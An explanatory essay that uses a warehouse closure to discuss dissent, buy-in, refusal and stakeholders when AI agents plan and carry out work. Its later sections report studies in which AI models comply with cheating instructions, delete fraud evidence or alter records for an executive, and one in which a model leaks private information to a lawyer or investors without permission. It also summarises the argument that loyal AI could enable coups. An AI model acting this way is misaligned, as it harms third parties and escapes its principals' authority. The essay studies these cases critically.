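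Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review each other's work, giving each coding agent its own reviewer, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to look for safety problems. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. A reviewer could object to one agent's piece of the software, but the safety lead was responsible for making the whole thing safe and could change it without asking.

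These experiments used only Claude models, and the researchers deliberately made the two goals incompatible. The results suggest that the warehouse chief would gain more from one agent that must check the whole closure and can hold back the notice on the North lease than from several agents that comment on the plan. But the chief would still have to tell that agent what to protect. If the safety document doesn't mention the fire station next to South, the agent responsible for safety may not consider that trucks could block the road.

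### How strongly someone objects

Even a very good simulated critic can predict that the drivers will object and explain why, but it can't tell the chief how much they mind, because that depends on the drivers themselves.

The fact that someone objects is also evidence that a plan is flawed, but only if that person doesn't object to everything. Suppose half of the chief's plans have a serious flaw, and the transport manager objects to eight in ten of the flawed plans and two in ten of the sound ones. When the manager objects, the chance that the plan is flawed rises from 50% to 80%, even before the chief hears the reasons. A devil's advocate, human or model, objects to every plan, so the fact that it objected leaves the chance at 50%, though the chief may still learn a lot from its arguments.

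The chief could instead tell an agent to object only when it finds a serious problem. If the agent turned out to be right often enough, its objections and its silence would be informative in the same way as the manager's. The agent would then be a useful judge of whether the plan will work, though it would still have nothing at stake.

A manager who opposes the chief may lose standing, so one who does it anyway probably cares about the outcome. But objections can also mislead, because a confident manager with a safe job may object loudly to a small problem while a temporary worker keeps quiet about a large one. People who don't dare to object may show their disagreement later by making little effort or refusing to do the work.

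The chief can therefore get a good deal from an agent when looking for new facts or quick criticism of a draft. But the chief has to hear from the people themselves to learn who opposes the closure and what would change their minds. The transport manager, for example, may argue for keeping North and lose, and the chief will then need that manager to move the trucks.

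## Buy-in: why people carry out a plan they helped to make

The transport manager who argued for keeping North and lost can now do only what the schedule requires. If a truck breaks down at South's gate on day 40, doing the minimum means reporting it and waiting for instructions, when the manager could instead call a repair firm, hold back the next two trucks and warn the foreman. No plan lists everything that can go wrong, so the closure depends partly on work that nobody has assigned.

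Buy-in is the willingness to do that work. The manager can buy in without agreeing with the plan, and can still think the closure is a mistake. Buy-in goes beyond compliance, which means doing what the plan requires, and beyond consent, which means allowing the plan to go ahead. The large customer could consent to deliveries from South without doing anything to help. *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer* uses "consensus" for something close to buy-in, where people have accepted the final choice and will cooperate in carrying it out, even if it doesn't completely satisfy them. This consensus combines commitment to the decision with a shared understanding of the reasons for it.

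Buy-in can change which plan is best. Suppose the agent's plan would gain the company $4 million with everyone's full effort, but people who merely complied would deliver 80% of that, or $3.2 million. A gentler version that keeps North open for two more weeks could gain at most $3.7 million, but if people bought into it and delivered 95% of that, the company would get about $3.5 million. An agent that compared only the maximum gains would choose the wrong plan. But the gentler version is better only if buy-in raises the share delivered from 80% to more than about 86.5%, so the chief needs to know how large the effect of buy-in is.

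### How taking part could lead to buy-in

If the chief had consulted the people at both warehouses, they might have bought into the plan for three reasons. The chief might have changed it to suit them, for example by letting the drivers keep their early shifts. They might have learned why the company wanted to close North and decided it made sense. Or they might have thought the process was fair because someone with the power to decide had listened to them, even if the plan had stayed the same.

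Drivers who keep their early shifts will be glad no matter who wrote the schedule, and the chief can explain the closure in a memo without consulting anyone. Fairness is harder to add afterwards because it depends on how the chief made the decision.

Accounts of failed changes rarely separate these reasons. Harvard Business School Publishing (2003) describes a company whose model workforce became mistrustful and resistant within months, while its performance plummeted. Management had launched a major change without asking for employees' views, explaining the reasons or making clear what it now expected of them. Any of these three omissions could have caused the problems, and management could have explained its reasons and expectations without consulting anybody.

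### The pajama factory

The most famous experiment on this question took place in 1947 at the Harwood pajama factory in Virginia. Lester Coch, its personnel manager, and the psychologist John French changed how several groups of workers did their jobs and set new piece rates, the amounts that workers earned per item. They published these results in 1948:

| How managers introduced the change | Workers | Quit within 40 days | Output afterwards |
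|---|---|---|---|
| Announced it and took questions | 18 | 17% | Stayed below its earlier level |
| Asked workers to choose representatives, who helped design the jobs and rates | 13 | None | Recovered in about two weeks |
| Asked every worker to help design the jobs and rates | 8 and 7, in two groups | None | Rose about 14% above its earlier level |

The groups were very small, and 17% of 18 workers is only three people. The groups also differed from the start. *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) points out that the psychologist Kurt Lewin had already singled out the 18 workers in the top row, describing them as deliberately limiting their output and turning on a colleague who produced too much. They might have resisted the change however managers introduced it.

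A follow-up partly answers this objection. Managers broke up the group after 32 days, then brought 13 of its members back together two and a half months later for another new job. This time all 13 helped to design the job, and they quickly reached the target. But they had worked elsewhere in the factory in the meantime, so the procedure was not the only thing that had changed.

Desmond and Wilson's other criticisms concern what the workers knew and what they could decide. Managers showed the participating groups two similar garments and told them that the price had halved in a year, although US consumer prices had risen 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. The factory's new union had the right to negotiate piece rates, but one of its officials later wrote that it hadn't known about the experiment. The factory's owner called that claim improbable. The workers could help design their jobs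 but saw no sign that managers would accept a lower target, and their pay did not rise to match their output. For these reasons, Desmond and Wilson think the researchers exposed themselves to a charge of "pseudo-democracy."

Later versions of the experiment, at other Harwood plants and in Norway, kept the unions fully informed and gave weaker support to the original conclusion. Even if the 1947 results are right, they don't show why participation helped, because the workers who took part changed the details of the plan, heard more about the reasons for it and may have thought the procedure was fairer.

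### Being heard without getting one's way

In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the effect of being heard from the effect of changing the decision. Students worked toward a target that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only after the decision was final, and the rest had no chance to give it. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

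So the foreman might think the procedure was fairer after a conversation that changes nothing. But the foreman wouldn't necessarily work harder, since seeing the procedure as fair is only one step toward buy-in.

Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza tested the next step in a 1995 experiment with management teams that already worked together. Team members thought the procedure was fairer when the leader considered their views and when those views influenced the decision. Members who thought it was fairer were more committed to the decision, more attached to the team and more trusting of its leader. Fairness explained only part of these effects, so the other two reasons may also contribute. The experiment measured commitment as an attitude, so it does not show how well the teams would have carried out the decision months later.

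A fair procedure seems to matter most to people who dislike the result. According to earlier research described in *High procedural fairness*, when people think a procedure was fair, their support for the decision depends less on whether it benefits them. A driver whose commute gets shorter will probably support the closure anyway, so the chief has more to gain by listening to one whose commute gets 40 minutes longer.

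Buy-in is also weak evidence that a plan is good. The consensus groups in Schweiger's 1986 experiment accepted their decisions most readily but made the worst recommendations. If the chief's meeting ends with everyone eager to close North, they may all have missed the same problem.

### How much difference participation makes

Research on real decisions seems to favor participation strongly. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, drew on 356 decisions in medium to large organizations in the US and Canada, about half of which failed. Managers were more likely to succeed if they got key people to participate, and more likely to fail if they imposed a solution, limited the search for alternatives or used their power to push the plan through. Yet they used failure-prone tactics in two out of three decisions.

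According to Ohio State University, Nutt asked a top official at each organization to suggest a decision and name two executives responsible for carrying it out, and then interviewed both executives. He distinguished four ways of carrying out a decision, including participation and edict, in which a manager orders the change. He counted a decision as a complete success if the organization adopted it and still used it two years later.

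This evidence can't show that edicts cause failure. Managers may issue an edict because they already face strong opposition or have no time to talk, and either problem could make a decision fail. The measure of success also fits the warehouse badly, because once the company has given up North's lease, the closure will probably last two years even if it loses money.

Reviews that combine many studies find smaller effects. In 1994 John Wagner reanalyzed one review of research on participation and compared it with ten others. He concluded that they all supported the finding that participation can improve performance and satisfaction, but with average effects small enough to raise doubts about their practical value. *Participation* (Mpaata and Handoko, 1998) describes a reply in which Gerald Ledford and Edward Lawler largely accepted this result but argued that limited participation has limited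 effects.

*Worker Participation and Productivity Meta Analysis* gives that reply some support. It compared firms that workers own and control with conventional firms that offer some form of participation, and found that participation was more strongly correlated with productivity in the worker-controlled firms. But worker-owners also keep the profits, so they have a reason to work hard even if they take no part in decisions.

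Participation may also improve the plan more than it improves people's willingness to carry it out. *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007) combined 36 studies of quality circles, groups of employees who meet regularly to solve problems in their own work. The average effect on performance was moderate, but the effect on attitudes was small. If quality circles worked mainly through buy-in, attitudes should probably have changed more, so performance may have improved because employees found better ways to do their jobs.

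What people are consulted about also matters. Mpaata and Handoko describe a 1994 study by Abraham Sagie and Meni Koslowsky, who compared participation in decisions about working methods with participation in strategic ones, such as whether to launch a new product. Participation in decisions about methods better predicted whether people accepted a change. The chief might therefore get much of the available buy-in by asking the foreman how to move the stock, even after deciding to close North.

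Consultation probably makes people see a decision as fairer and feel more committed to it, but the evidence that they then work harder is much weaker. The chief shouldn't give up $300,000 of possible gains in the hope of extra effort alone. Consultation is more likely to pay for itself if the plan needs a lot of unassigned work from people it makes worse off, or if they also know something that would improve it.

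### Meta's Project OT

The drivers keep their jobs, but Meta asked for cooperation with Project OT, its plan to hand much of the company's work to AI, from people who had reason to fear losing theirs. Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* that Zuckerberg and his top lieutenants came up with the plan in January 2026 at a retreat at his compound in Hawaii. Smaller teams of people would oversee the AI agents. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and a second wave of changes in November.

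In April, Meta told its US employees that it would record their keystrokes, clicks and screens to train AI agents to do office work, according to SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), which retells the Reuters investigation. The share of favorable answers in the company's twice-yearly staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Employees had concluded that the AI projects were partly meant to replace them. On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts, but Meta still began the first layoffs the next day, cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

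*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) notes that Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. The plan may have failed because a few executives made it without the people who had to live with it, but there are other possible reasons. The company's data also showed that AI agents were producing far more code without a matching increase in new features, and investors were questioning its spending on AI.

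People made this plan, so the case doesn't show what happens when an agent makes one. It also doesn't show that consultation would have prevented the revolt. Many employees would have opposed losing their jobs even if Meta had consulted them, and an earlier discussion might only have started the revolt in February.

Canceling part of the plan didn't restore goodwill. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes a company left with low morale and a "mercenary" culture after the reversal. Similarly, even if the warehouse chief withdrew a bad schedule within an hour, the drivers might be less willing to help with the next one.

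### When an agent does the asking

The chief could tell the planning agent to consult everyone at both warehouses. If the agent can change the plan, it can let the drivers keep their early shifts as easily as a human planner could. It may be better at explaining the reasons, because it can talk to the night shift at three in the morning and answer the same question 50 times. But it can pass on only the reasons it has. If the chief approved the closure without thinking much about why, the agent may give convincing reasons that nobody in the company actually holds.

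It is less clear whether people would regard this procedure as fair. In a 2025 field experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. So people may accept an AI that asks the questions if a person makes the decision, which is how the chief's agent would work. But the result may not apply to North, where people would be talking about losing their workplace rather than applying for a job.

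Other research from 2025 suggests that people care who is listening. In nine studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants, people found supportive replies written by an AI more empathic if they believed a person had written them. The foreman may get a thoughtful answer about overtime from the agent and still feel that nobody has heard the complaint.

Earlier studies looked at decisions that algorithms made themselves. In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. Drivers might therefore accept an agent's timetable but object if it chose which of them to lay off. In 2020 David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found that people thought algorithms would ignore personal qualities and circumstances that are hard to measure, which is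 one likely reason for the difference. People may have this objection less often to an agent that can discuss a driver's childcare problems than to the algorithms they had in mind then.

In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standards didn't make the division seem fairer, and explaining the result had mixed effects, partly because some people then noticed they had done worse than others. Letting the group adjust the division made it seem fairer in every case. If this also holds at work, the agent would do better to let the drivers rearrange their shifts than to send them a longer explanation.

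### Consultation that people think is a sham

Asking for opinions can also do harm. In a 2012 survey, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied "pseudo voice", in which managers ask employees for their views without intending to consider them. Employees who thought their managers did this spoke up less and had more conflict with one another. A survey can't show which came first, and people who already distrust their managers may be quicker to see a consultation as a sham.

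This seems to conflict with the finding of Lind and colleagues that letting people give their views makes a procedure seem fairer even when they can't change the decision. The difference may be that the students knew the decision was final when they spoke, so the invitation did not mislead them. Employees who believe they can still change a plan may feel cheated when they learn that the chief had already signed it. The chief can avoid this by telling the agent to say which parts of the plan are still open. For example, the agent could honestly offer the foreman a limited say by telling him, "We are closing North, but we haven't chosen the date."

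An agent makes it easier to run a sham consultation, even by accident. It could interview 200 people in an afternoon and give the chief a one-page summary, which the chief might not read. When a chief spends a morning on the South dock, people can see that the chief took time to listen. An interview with an agent takes almost none of the chief's time, so it's weaker evidence that the chief cares about the answers.

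The agent could make up for some of this by telling each person what happened to their suggestion. For example, it could tell the foreman that the schedule now allows only six trucks an hour, but the chief rejected a later closing date because of the rent. The chief would have to read the suggestions and make those choices, or the message would be part of the sham. Such messages seem likely to help, but the experiments on fairness do not show whether they would work as well as a conversation with the chief.

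### When AI agents carry out the plan

AI agents might also carry out part of the closure, such as booking trucks, writing to customers and updating the stock records. They would not work harder if the chief let them keep early shifts or listened to their complaints, so winning them over does not matter the way it does with the drivers.

Agents still need to know the reasons for a plan. An agent that knows only the limit of "six trucks an hour" may apply it to small vans that don't have to turn in the yard, or let trucks wait on the road as long as no more than six arrive each hour. If it knows that waiting trucks could block the fire station, it can handle both cases better. Explaining the reasons to people helps both their willingness and their judgment, while the chief explains them to agents mainly to improve judgment.

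AI agents can also leave unassigned work undone, as happened in the agent teams that built the intensive-care software. A safety lead and a safety document together helped those teams, so clear responsibility may do for AI implementers some of what buy-in does for people.

Replacing people with agents also gives the chief less reason to choose a plan that workers can live with, because the chief depends less on their goodwill. But carrying out the change usually still depends on people. Project OT would eventually have left Meta with fewer employees to win over, but until then the company needed its existing staff to make the new system work. At the warehouse, agents may book every truck, but the drivers still have to turn up and drive them.

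## When those who carry out the plan can refuse

The drivers still have to turn up, so the chief has to consider whether they will. Some might resign when they hear about the closure, and others might stay but refuse extra shifts. The large customer could move its business to a competitor.

Refusal limits the chief in a way that dissent doesn't. The transport manager can argue for keeping North, and the chief can learn from the argument and still close it. But if half the drivers won't work out of South, a plan that needs all of them will fail, even if none of them objects to it aloud.

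The possibility of refusal can check a plan even when no one refuses. A chief who expects trouble from the drivers may choose a later closing date, and the final plan won't show that the drivers were the reason. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) gives the example of a manager who tells the sales staff to push one product. Staff who prefer another product can undermine the order by selling the first one halfheartedly, so the manager may have to let them choose.

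### A model of a leader and an implementer

Economists have worked out when a company gains from this kind of resistance. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a leader who chooses a project and an implementer who carries it out. "Dissent" in the paper means that the two prefer different projects. Nobody in the model argues, so "reluctance" is a better word here.

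Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's 2005 version of the paper has three players: the leader, the implementer and an owner who wants profit. There are two possible projects, each equally likely to be the right one. Events happen in this order:

1. The owner decides how likely the implementer is to share the leader's favorite project, for example by choosing what kind of person to hire.
2. The leader privately sees evidence about which project is right. The evidence is correct with probability α, which is more than one half. The leader then orders a project and can't change the order.
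3. The implementer finds out which project they prefer and how much effort it would take, then decides whether to work hard.
4. The project succeeds if it was the right one and the implementer worked hard. Otherwise it fails.

The leader and the implementer both enjoy success, and enjoy it more if the project was their favorite. The implementer works hard if

μ × b ≥ c

where μ is how likely the implementer thinks it is that the leader ordered the right project, b is the satisfaction that success would bring, and c is the cost of working hard.

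One of the two benefits of reluctance in this model is that the leader makes better use of evidence. A leader who is certain that the implementer favors the same project can order it every time, whatever the evidence, and count on a willing worker. The leader has less to gain from ignoring the evidence if the implementer may prefer the other project.

The other benefit is credibility. Suppose the evidence is right 80% of the time, and the implementer values success at a disliked project at 10 and avoiding hard work at 6. If the leader is known to follow the evidence, the implementer expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from working hard, and does so. If the leader is known to order the same project every time, the implementer learns nothing from the order about which project is right, expects only 0.5 × 10 = 5, and doesn't work hard.

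The cost is lower motivation, because an implementer with different tastes will sometimes have to work on a project they dislike. Landier and colleagues combine the three effects by multiplying them. Suppose that the chance of hard work rises in proportion to the satisfaction the implementer expects, and that a disliked project brings half as much satisfaction as a favorite. The table compares a company whose leader follows the evidence because of possible reluctance with one where everybody has the same favorite:

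| Evidence is right | Better choices | More credible orders | Lower motivation | Combined effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 0.75 | × 1.08 |
| 55% of the time | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 0.75 | × 0.91 |

So reluctance helps when the leader has useful evidence but might otherwise follow personal taste instead. If the leader's evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the company does better with people who all like the same project.

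Too much reluctance removes the benefit. If the implementer almost certainly prefers the other project, the leader may order that one regardless of the evidence. The choice then follows the implementer's taste instead of the leader's.

### A simplified illustration

The following example is much simpler than the model. It leaves out credibility and fixes the implementer's effort in advance to show only how reluctance changes a choice.

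Suppose the company keeps both warehouses, and the chief must decide where to install a new sorting line. The chief used to run North and values success there at 1.6 and success at South at 1. The company values success at either site equally. The evidence favors each site equally often. If the installation crew makes a full effort, the line succeeds with probability 0.6 at the site the evidence favors and 0.4 at the other.

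When the evidence favors South, North is worth 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 to a chief with an obedient crew and South is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, so the chief chooses North. If the crew dislikes working at North and would give only 80% effort there, the chance of success at North falls by a fifth. North is then worth 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51, so the chief chooses South.

| Crew's effort at North | Choice when evidence favors North | Choice when evidence favors South | Average chance of success |
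|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | North | North | 0.50 |
| 80% | North | South | 0.54 |
| 50% | North | South | 0.45 |
| 40% | South | South | 0.50 |

Moderate reluctance among the crew helps the company because the chief starts to follow the evidence. Strong reluctance hurts it because, when the crew's effort at North falls to 50%, the chief makes the same choices as at 80% but the line fails there more often. At 40%, the chief gives up on North altogether. The company does better than it would with an obedient crew only if effort at North is between about 67% and 94%.

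The crew's reluctance can improve the chief's decision only if the chief anticipates it. A chief who expects full effort and gets 80% will choose North every time, and the average chance of success will fall to 0.40, lower than in any row of the table. A planning agent could cause this mistake if it treats the crew as a list of skills and available hours. The crew could still hold back, but the chief would find out only after choosing the site.

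If AI agents could do all the work, they might give full effort at either site. The first row would then apply, and nothing would stop the chief from choosing North every time.

### Why a leader might prefer obedience

The crew's reluctance helps the company but makes the chief worse off. By the chief's own values, the sorting line is worth 0.80 on average with an obedient crew and 0.68 with a crew that gives North 80% effort, so a chief who could choose the crew would choose the obedient one.

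Landier and colleagues reach a similar result. When the leader's evidence is moderately reliable, the leader may want to hire someone who favors the same project, even though the owner would prefer someone more independent. The two agree on whom to hire when the evidence is very reliable or nearly useless.

They illustrate the temptation with Jean-Marie Messier, who ran the media company Vivendi. In his 1999 autobiography, Messier wrote that he wanted top executives who stood up for their convictions. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that he had hired all but two of them himself, after checking that they shared his vision and values. Vivendi's expensive acquisitions led to his fall about three years later. One case can't show that more independent executives would have stopped the purchases.

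A companion study found that listed US companies with more top executives who had joined before the current chief executive tended to be more profitable. Landier and colleagues say this isn't a test of their theory, since other explanations are possible. For example, executives may stay longer at companies that are doing well.

An executive who replaces staff with agents may unintentionally end up with a workforce as agreeable as Messier's. Agents could also weaken the position of the staff who remain. In Marino and colleagues' model, a manager has less power over workers who are expensive to replace, and they found in US survey data that such workers did have more autonomy. If an agent can take over a dispatcher's job in a day, the chief has less reason to worry about what the dispatcher will refuse to do.

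### Asking people and AI to cheat

Some refusals protect people outside the company. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether AI systems refuse dishonest instructions as often as people do.

In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the results of ten die rolls. The writers earned more money when the reported results were higher. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for following the instructions. A second experiment used a tax game in which any money players did not declare reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

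People and GPT-4 nearly always followed honest instructions. They differed when the instructions asked them to cheat as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*:

| Task | People who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

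The difference grows if a dishonest plan needs several people. If three people must each agree to cheat, and each independently does so 42% of the time, all three will agree only about 7% of the time. Three agents that each comply 93% of the time will all comply about 80% of the time. Real colleagues influence each other, and copies of the same model may all comply or all refuse, so these figures only illustrate why needing more people can be a stronger check.

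The experiments may overstate how often employees refuse. The human agents were strangers doing a short online task for small sums, and they lost only a bonus by refusing, whereas a foreman who refuses the chief could lose their job. The models are also old. Besides GPT-4, Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which also complied with most of the fully dishonest requests.

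Warnings against cheating reduced compliance. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. A company could add such bans automatically, but it would have to know in advance what kind of cheating to forbid.

People also found it easier to ask for dishonesty when they didn't have to spell it out. About 95% were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set a machine's goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

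This matters for the warehouse, where the night shift reaches its loading rate by skipping a safety check. The chief may tell an agent to move the stock in 90 days without mentioning the check. A human planner who knew about the skipping might ask whether it should continue, and the chief would have to say yes or no. If an agent builds the schedule around the recorded rate without raising the issue, the chief doesn't have to answer.

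### Newer models

Models released since those experiments vary widely in what they refuse. In January 2026, *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) gave 16 models a much more serious request. Each model played an agent that monitored messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee who had found evidence of fraud confronted the chief executive, then sent a message saying he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages.

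Twelve of the models deleted evidence in at least half of their ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted any. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. Rivasseau didn't test people, so the experiment can't show how the models compare with human staff.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll experiment but never deleted this evidence. A model that refuses to cover up a violent crime may still help with a small lie, so an executive can't predict an agent's behavior in one case from its behavior in the other.

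*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested a case closer to ordinary office work. A founder who was closing a startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often the agent altered company records that could have been evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

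Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the models. They searched for scenarios that produced bad behavior and developed this one mainly with two models, so a different version might have led other models to behave badly. But the results show that some models from 2026 would still help to hide a fraud.

Agents can also go too far in opposing a plan. In some runs, GPT-5.5 sent the founder's private information to a lawyer or warned the investors without permission. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse to help with illicit acts but should not act as an enforcer of the law. Refusing is also safer if the agent has misunderstood, because the founder can explain a legitimate payment, but nobody can take back a message to investors.

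### The political version of the argument

The same check works on a much larger scale in politics. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could do their jobs and were loyal to one leader would remove that dependence. The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, in governments and armies that have come to rely on it.

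A warehouse chief has much less power than a head of state, and the company's board, the courts and customers can still stop the chief. But both leaders used to need other people's cooperation and may no longer need it.

### Agents that follow the law

One reply is that developers can build agents that refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents be loyal to their principals only within the law, and that the law require this at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen," which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their principals into trouble.

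The proposal extends an old principle. An employee who breaks the law on the boss's orders can still be punished, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains in summarizing the proposal. An AI agent does not fear prison, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design it to obey the law. They argue that current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate every law into code.

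Such agents might be more dependable than people in some ways. A clerk who fears losing a job may falsify a record, but an agent doesn't depend on a wage. If developers can make refusal reliable, an agent might be less likely to carry out the chief's illegal plan than the staff it replaced.

It is difficult to make an AI agent refuse reliably. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), most models always followed a strictly worded rule when they had no incentive to break it. Some broke it under pressure from the company, and some broke it when told the penalty, perhaps because a stated fine looks like the price of breaking the rule.

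Developers would also have to decide how strictly an agent should apply the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An agent that refuses too often would be less useful. Somebody also has to decide how the agent should interpret an ambiguous law. Some participants at the workshop worried that treating agents as having legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

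Even a perfectly law-abiding agent would replace only part of the check. It might refuse to falsify the safety records, but it would have no legal reason to refuse a closure that merely loses money. Landier and colleagues' model is about decisions that are legal but poor, which they think do far more damage overall than fraud.

A company could also let the agent hold up poor decisions, for example with a rule that it can't give notice on the North lease until the foreman has approved the truck schedule. The chief would need to know about the rule in advance, because hidden resistance would cause delays without improving the choice. But the rule would do little if the chief could switch it off. Landier and colleagues suggest that a chief executive should need the board's consent to fire the finance chief, and a company could also require the board's consent to switch off the agent's rule.

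### When resistance blocks a good plan

People who can refuse don't always use that power well. The installation crew disliked North whatever the evidence showed, and its reluctance helped only because it happened to offset the chief's bias. Suppose a different chief values both sites equally. With an obedient crew, this chief always follows the evidence, and the average chance of success is 0.60. With a crew that puts only 80% effort into North, that chance falls to 0.54.

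Workers' power to resist a plan also doesn't depend on whether they are right about it. In Marino and colleagues' model, workers who are costly to replace or can easily find other jobs get more control over their work, even if they know no more than the manager. For example, a driver with a rare license could block a sensible schedule to keep a favorite route.

Marino and colleagues also describe university professors who can sabotage a dean's teaching standards by applying them halfheartedly. The professors may be doing this to protect their students from a bad idea or to avoid rewriting their lectures. The dean, who isn't in the classroom, may not be able to tell which.

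It would be a mistake for the warehouse chief to remove every chance to refuse or to give in to every threat. If the drivers say they won't work from South, the chief needs to find out why. Longer commutes might call for more pay, while a dangerous entrance would call for a different plan. An agent that carries out every order doesn't give the chief this warning, though it also doesn't oppose a plan just to keep a favorite route.

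## Whose preferences count, and who settles conflicts between them

The driver with a rare license can block a sensible schedule by refusing it. A temporary packer who loses a job when North closes has no such power, so if the chief listens only to people who can refuse, the plan will suit the driver. The packer may have a better claim to be heard, but the planning agent must first identify the packer as someone the plan affects.

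### Finding out who is missing

The business scholar R. Edward Freeman brought the word "stakeholder" into the study of organizations in 1984. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes a wide and a narrow definition. The wide definition includes anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the pursuit of an organization's purpose. The narrow one includes only those whose support the organization needs to exist.

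In the warehouse case, the wide definition covers the foreman, the night shift, the drivers, the large customer and the packer. It also covers North's landlord, the café where North's staff buy lunch and the fire station next to South. It leaves out almost no one, so it doesn't help an agent decide whom to ask first. But it might miss a retired manager who once closed another of the company's warehouses, because the closure doesn't affect the manager, who can affect it only if somebody thinks to call.

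The narrow definition includes the drivers and warehouse staff as groups, and the large customer if the company depends on it. It leaves out the packer, the café and the fire station, because the company would survive without them.

In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay more attention to people who seem to have more of three attributes. A person has power if they can make the company do something it otherwise wouldn't, legitimacy if others would see their claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is pressing and matters a great deal to them.

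| Who | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if deliveries are at risk |
| Drivers | Yes, if they are hard to replace | Yes | Yes, once they hear of the plan |
| Temporary packer at North | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fire station next to South | Some, through the council | Yes | Not until trucks block the road |
| Retired manager | No | Makes no claim | No |

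The test mainly explains whom managers notice, so it's a poor way to find people they have overlooked. An agent that applied it to the chief's email would rank the customer first because the customer writes often, and the agent might never come across the packer.

An agent could start from the plan instead. For each task, it could ask who will do the work, who will have to change something because of it, who is nearby when it happens and who has done it before. "End the temporary contracts at North" leads to the packer, and "send 45 trucks a day to South" leads to the foreman and the drivers. The agent could then compare these people with those it has heard from. It would find the fire station only if it looked at a map and thought about where trucks would wait.

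A list like this can become too long to use. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could speak for people who are too numerous or too far from the subject to take part. For the residents near South, a call to the council might be enough.

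### Three reasons to consult someone

The chief might consult people because they know something useful, because the plan needs their cooperation, or because their interests matter in themselves. The foreman qualifies on all three grounds, but other people qualify on only one:

| Reason | Example | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Their knowledge serves the chief's goal | The retired manager, who remembers what went wrong last time | When the agent can get the same facts elsewhere |
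| The plan needs their cooperation | A driver with a rare license | When someone else, or an AI agent, can do the work |
| Their interests matter in themselves | The packer | As long as the plan affects them, it doesn't |

The first two reasons follow from the chief's own goal, so an agent that cared only about the $4 million would still have a motive to consult the retired manager and the driver. Acting on the third can cost money without serving that goal. Suppose giving 20 temporary packers a month's notice would cost $60,000 and make the closure no smoother. An agent that considers only the chief's gain will leave the notice out of its plan. Whether the company should pay for it depends on what it owes the packers.

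Better AI weakens the first two reasons but not the third. A company that has treated its staff well because it depended on them may not find out whether it had any other reason until AI reduces that dependence.

The agent can also give weight to people's interests without asking them. It can safely assume that the packers would like more notice, but not that they would prefer notice to a cash payment or a job at South.

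### What an agent owes people it doesn't work for

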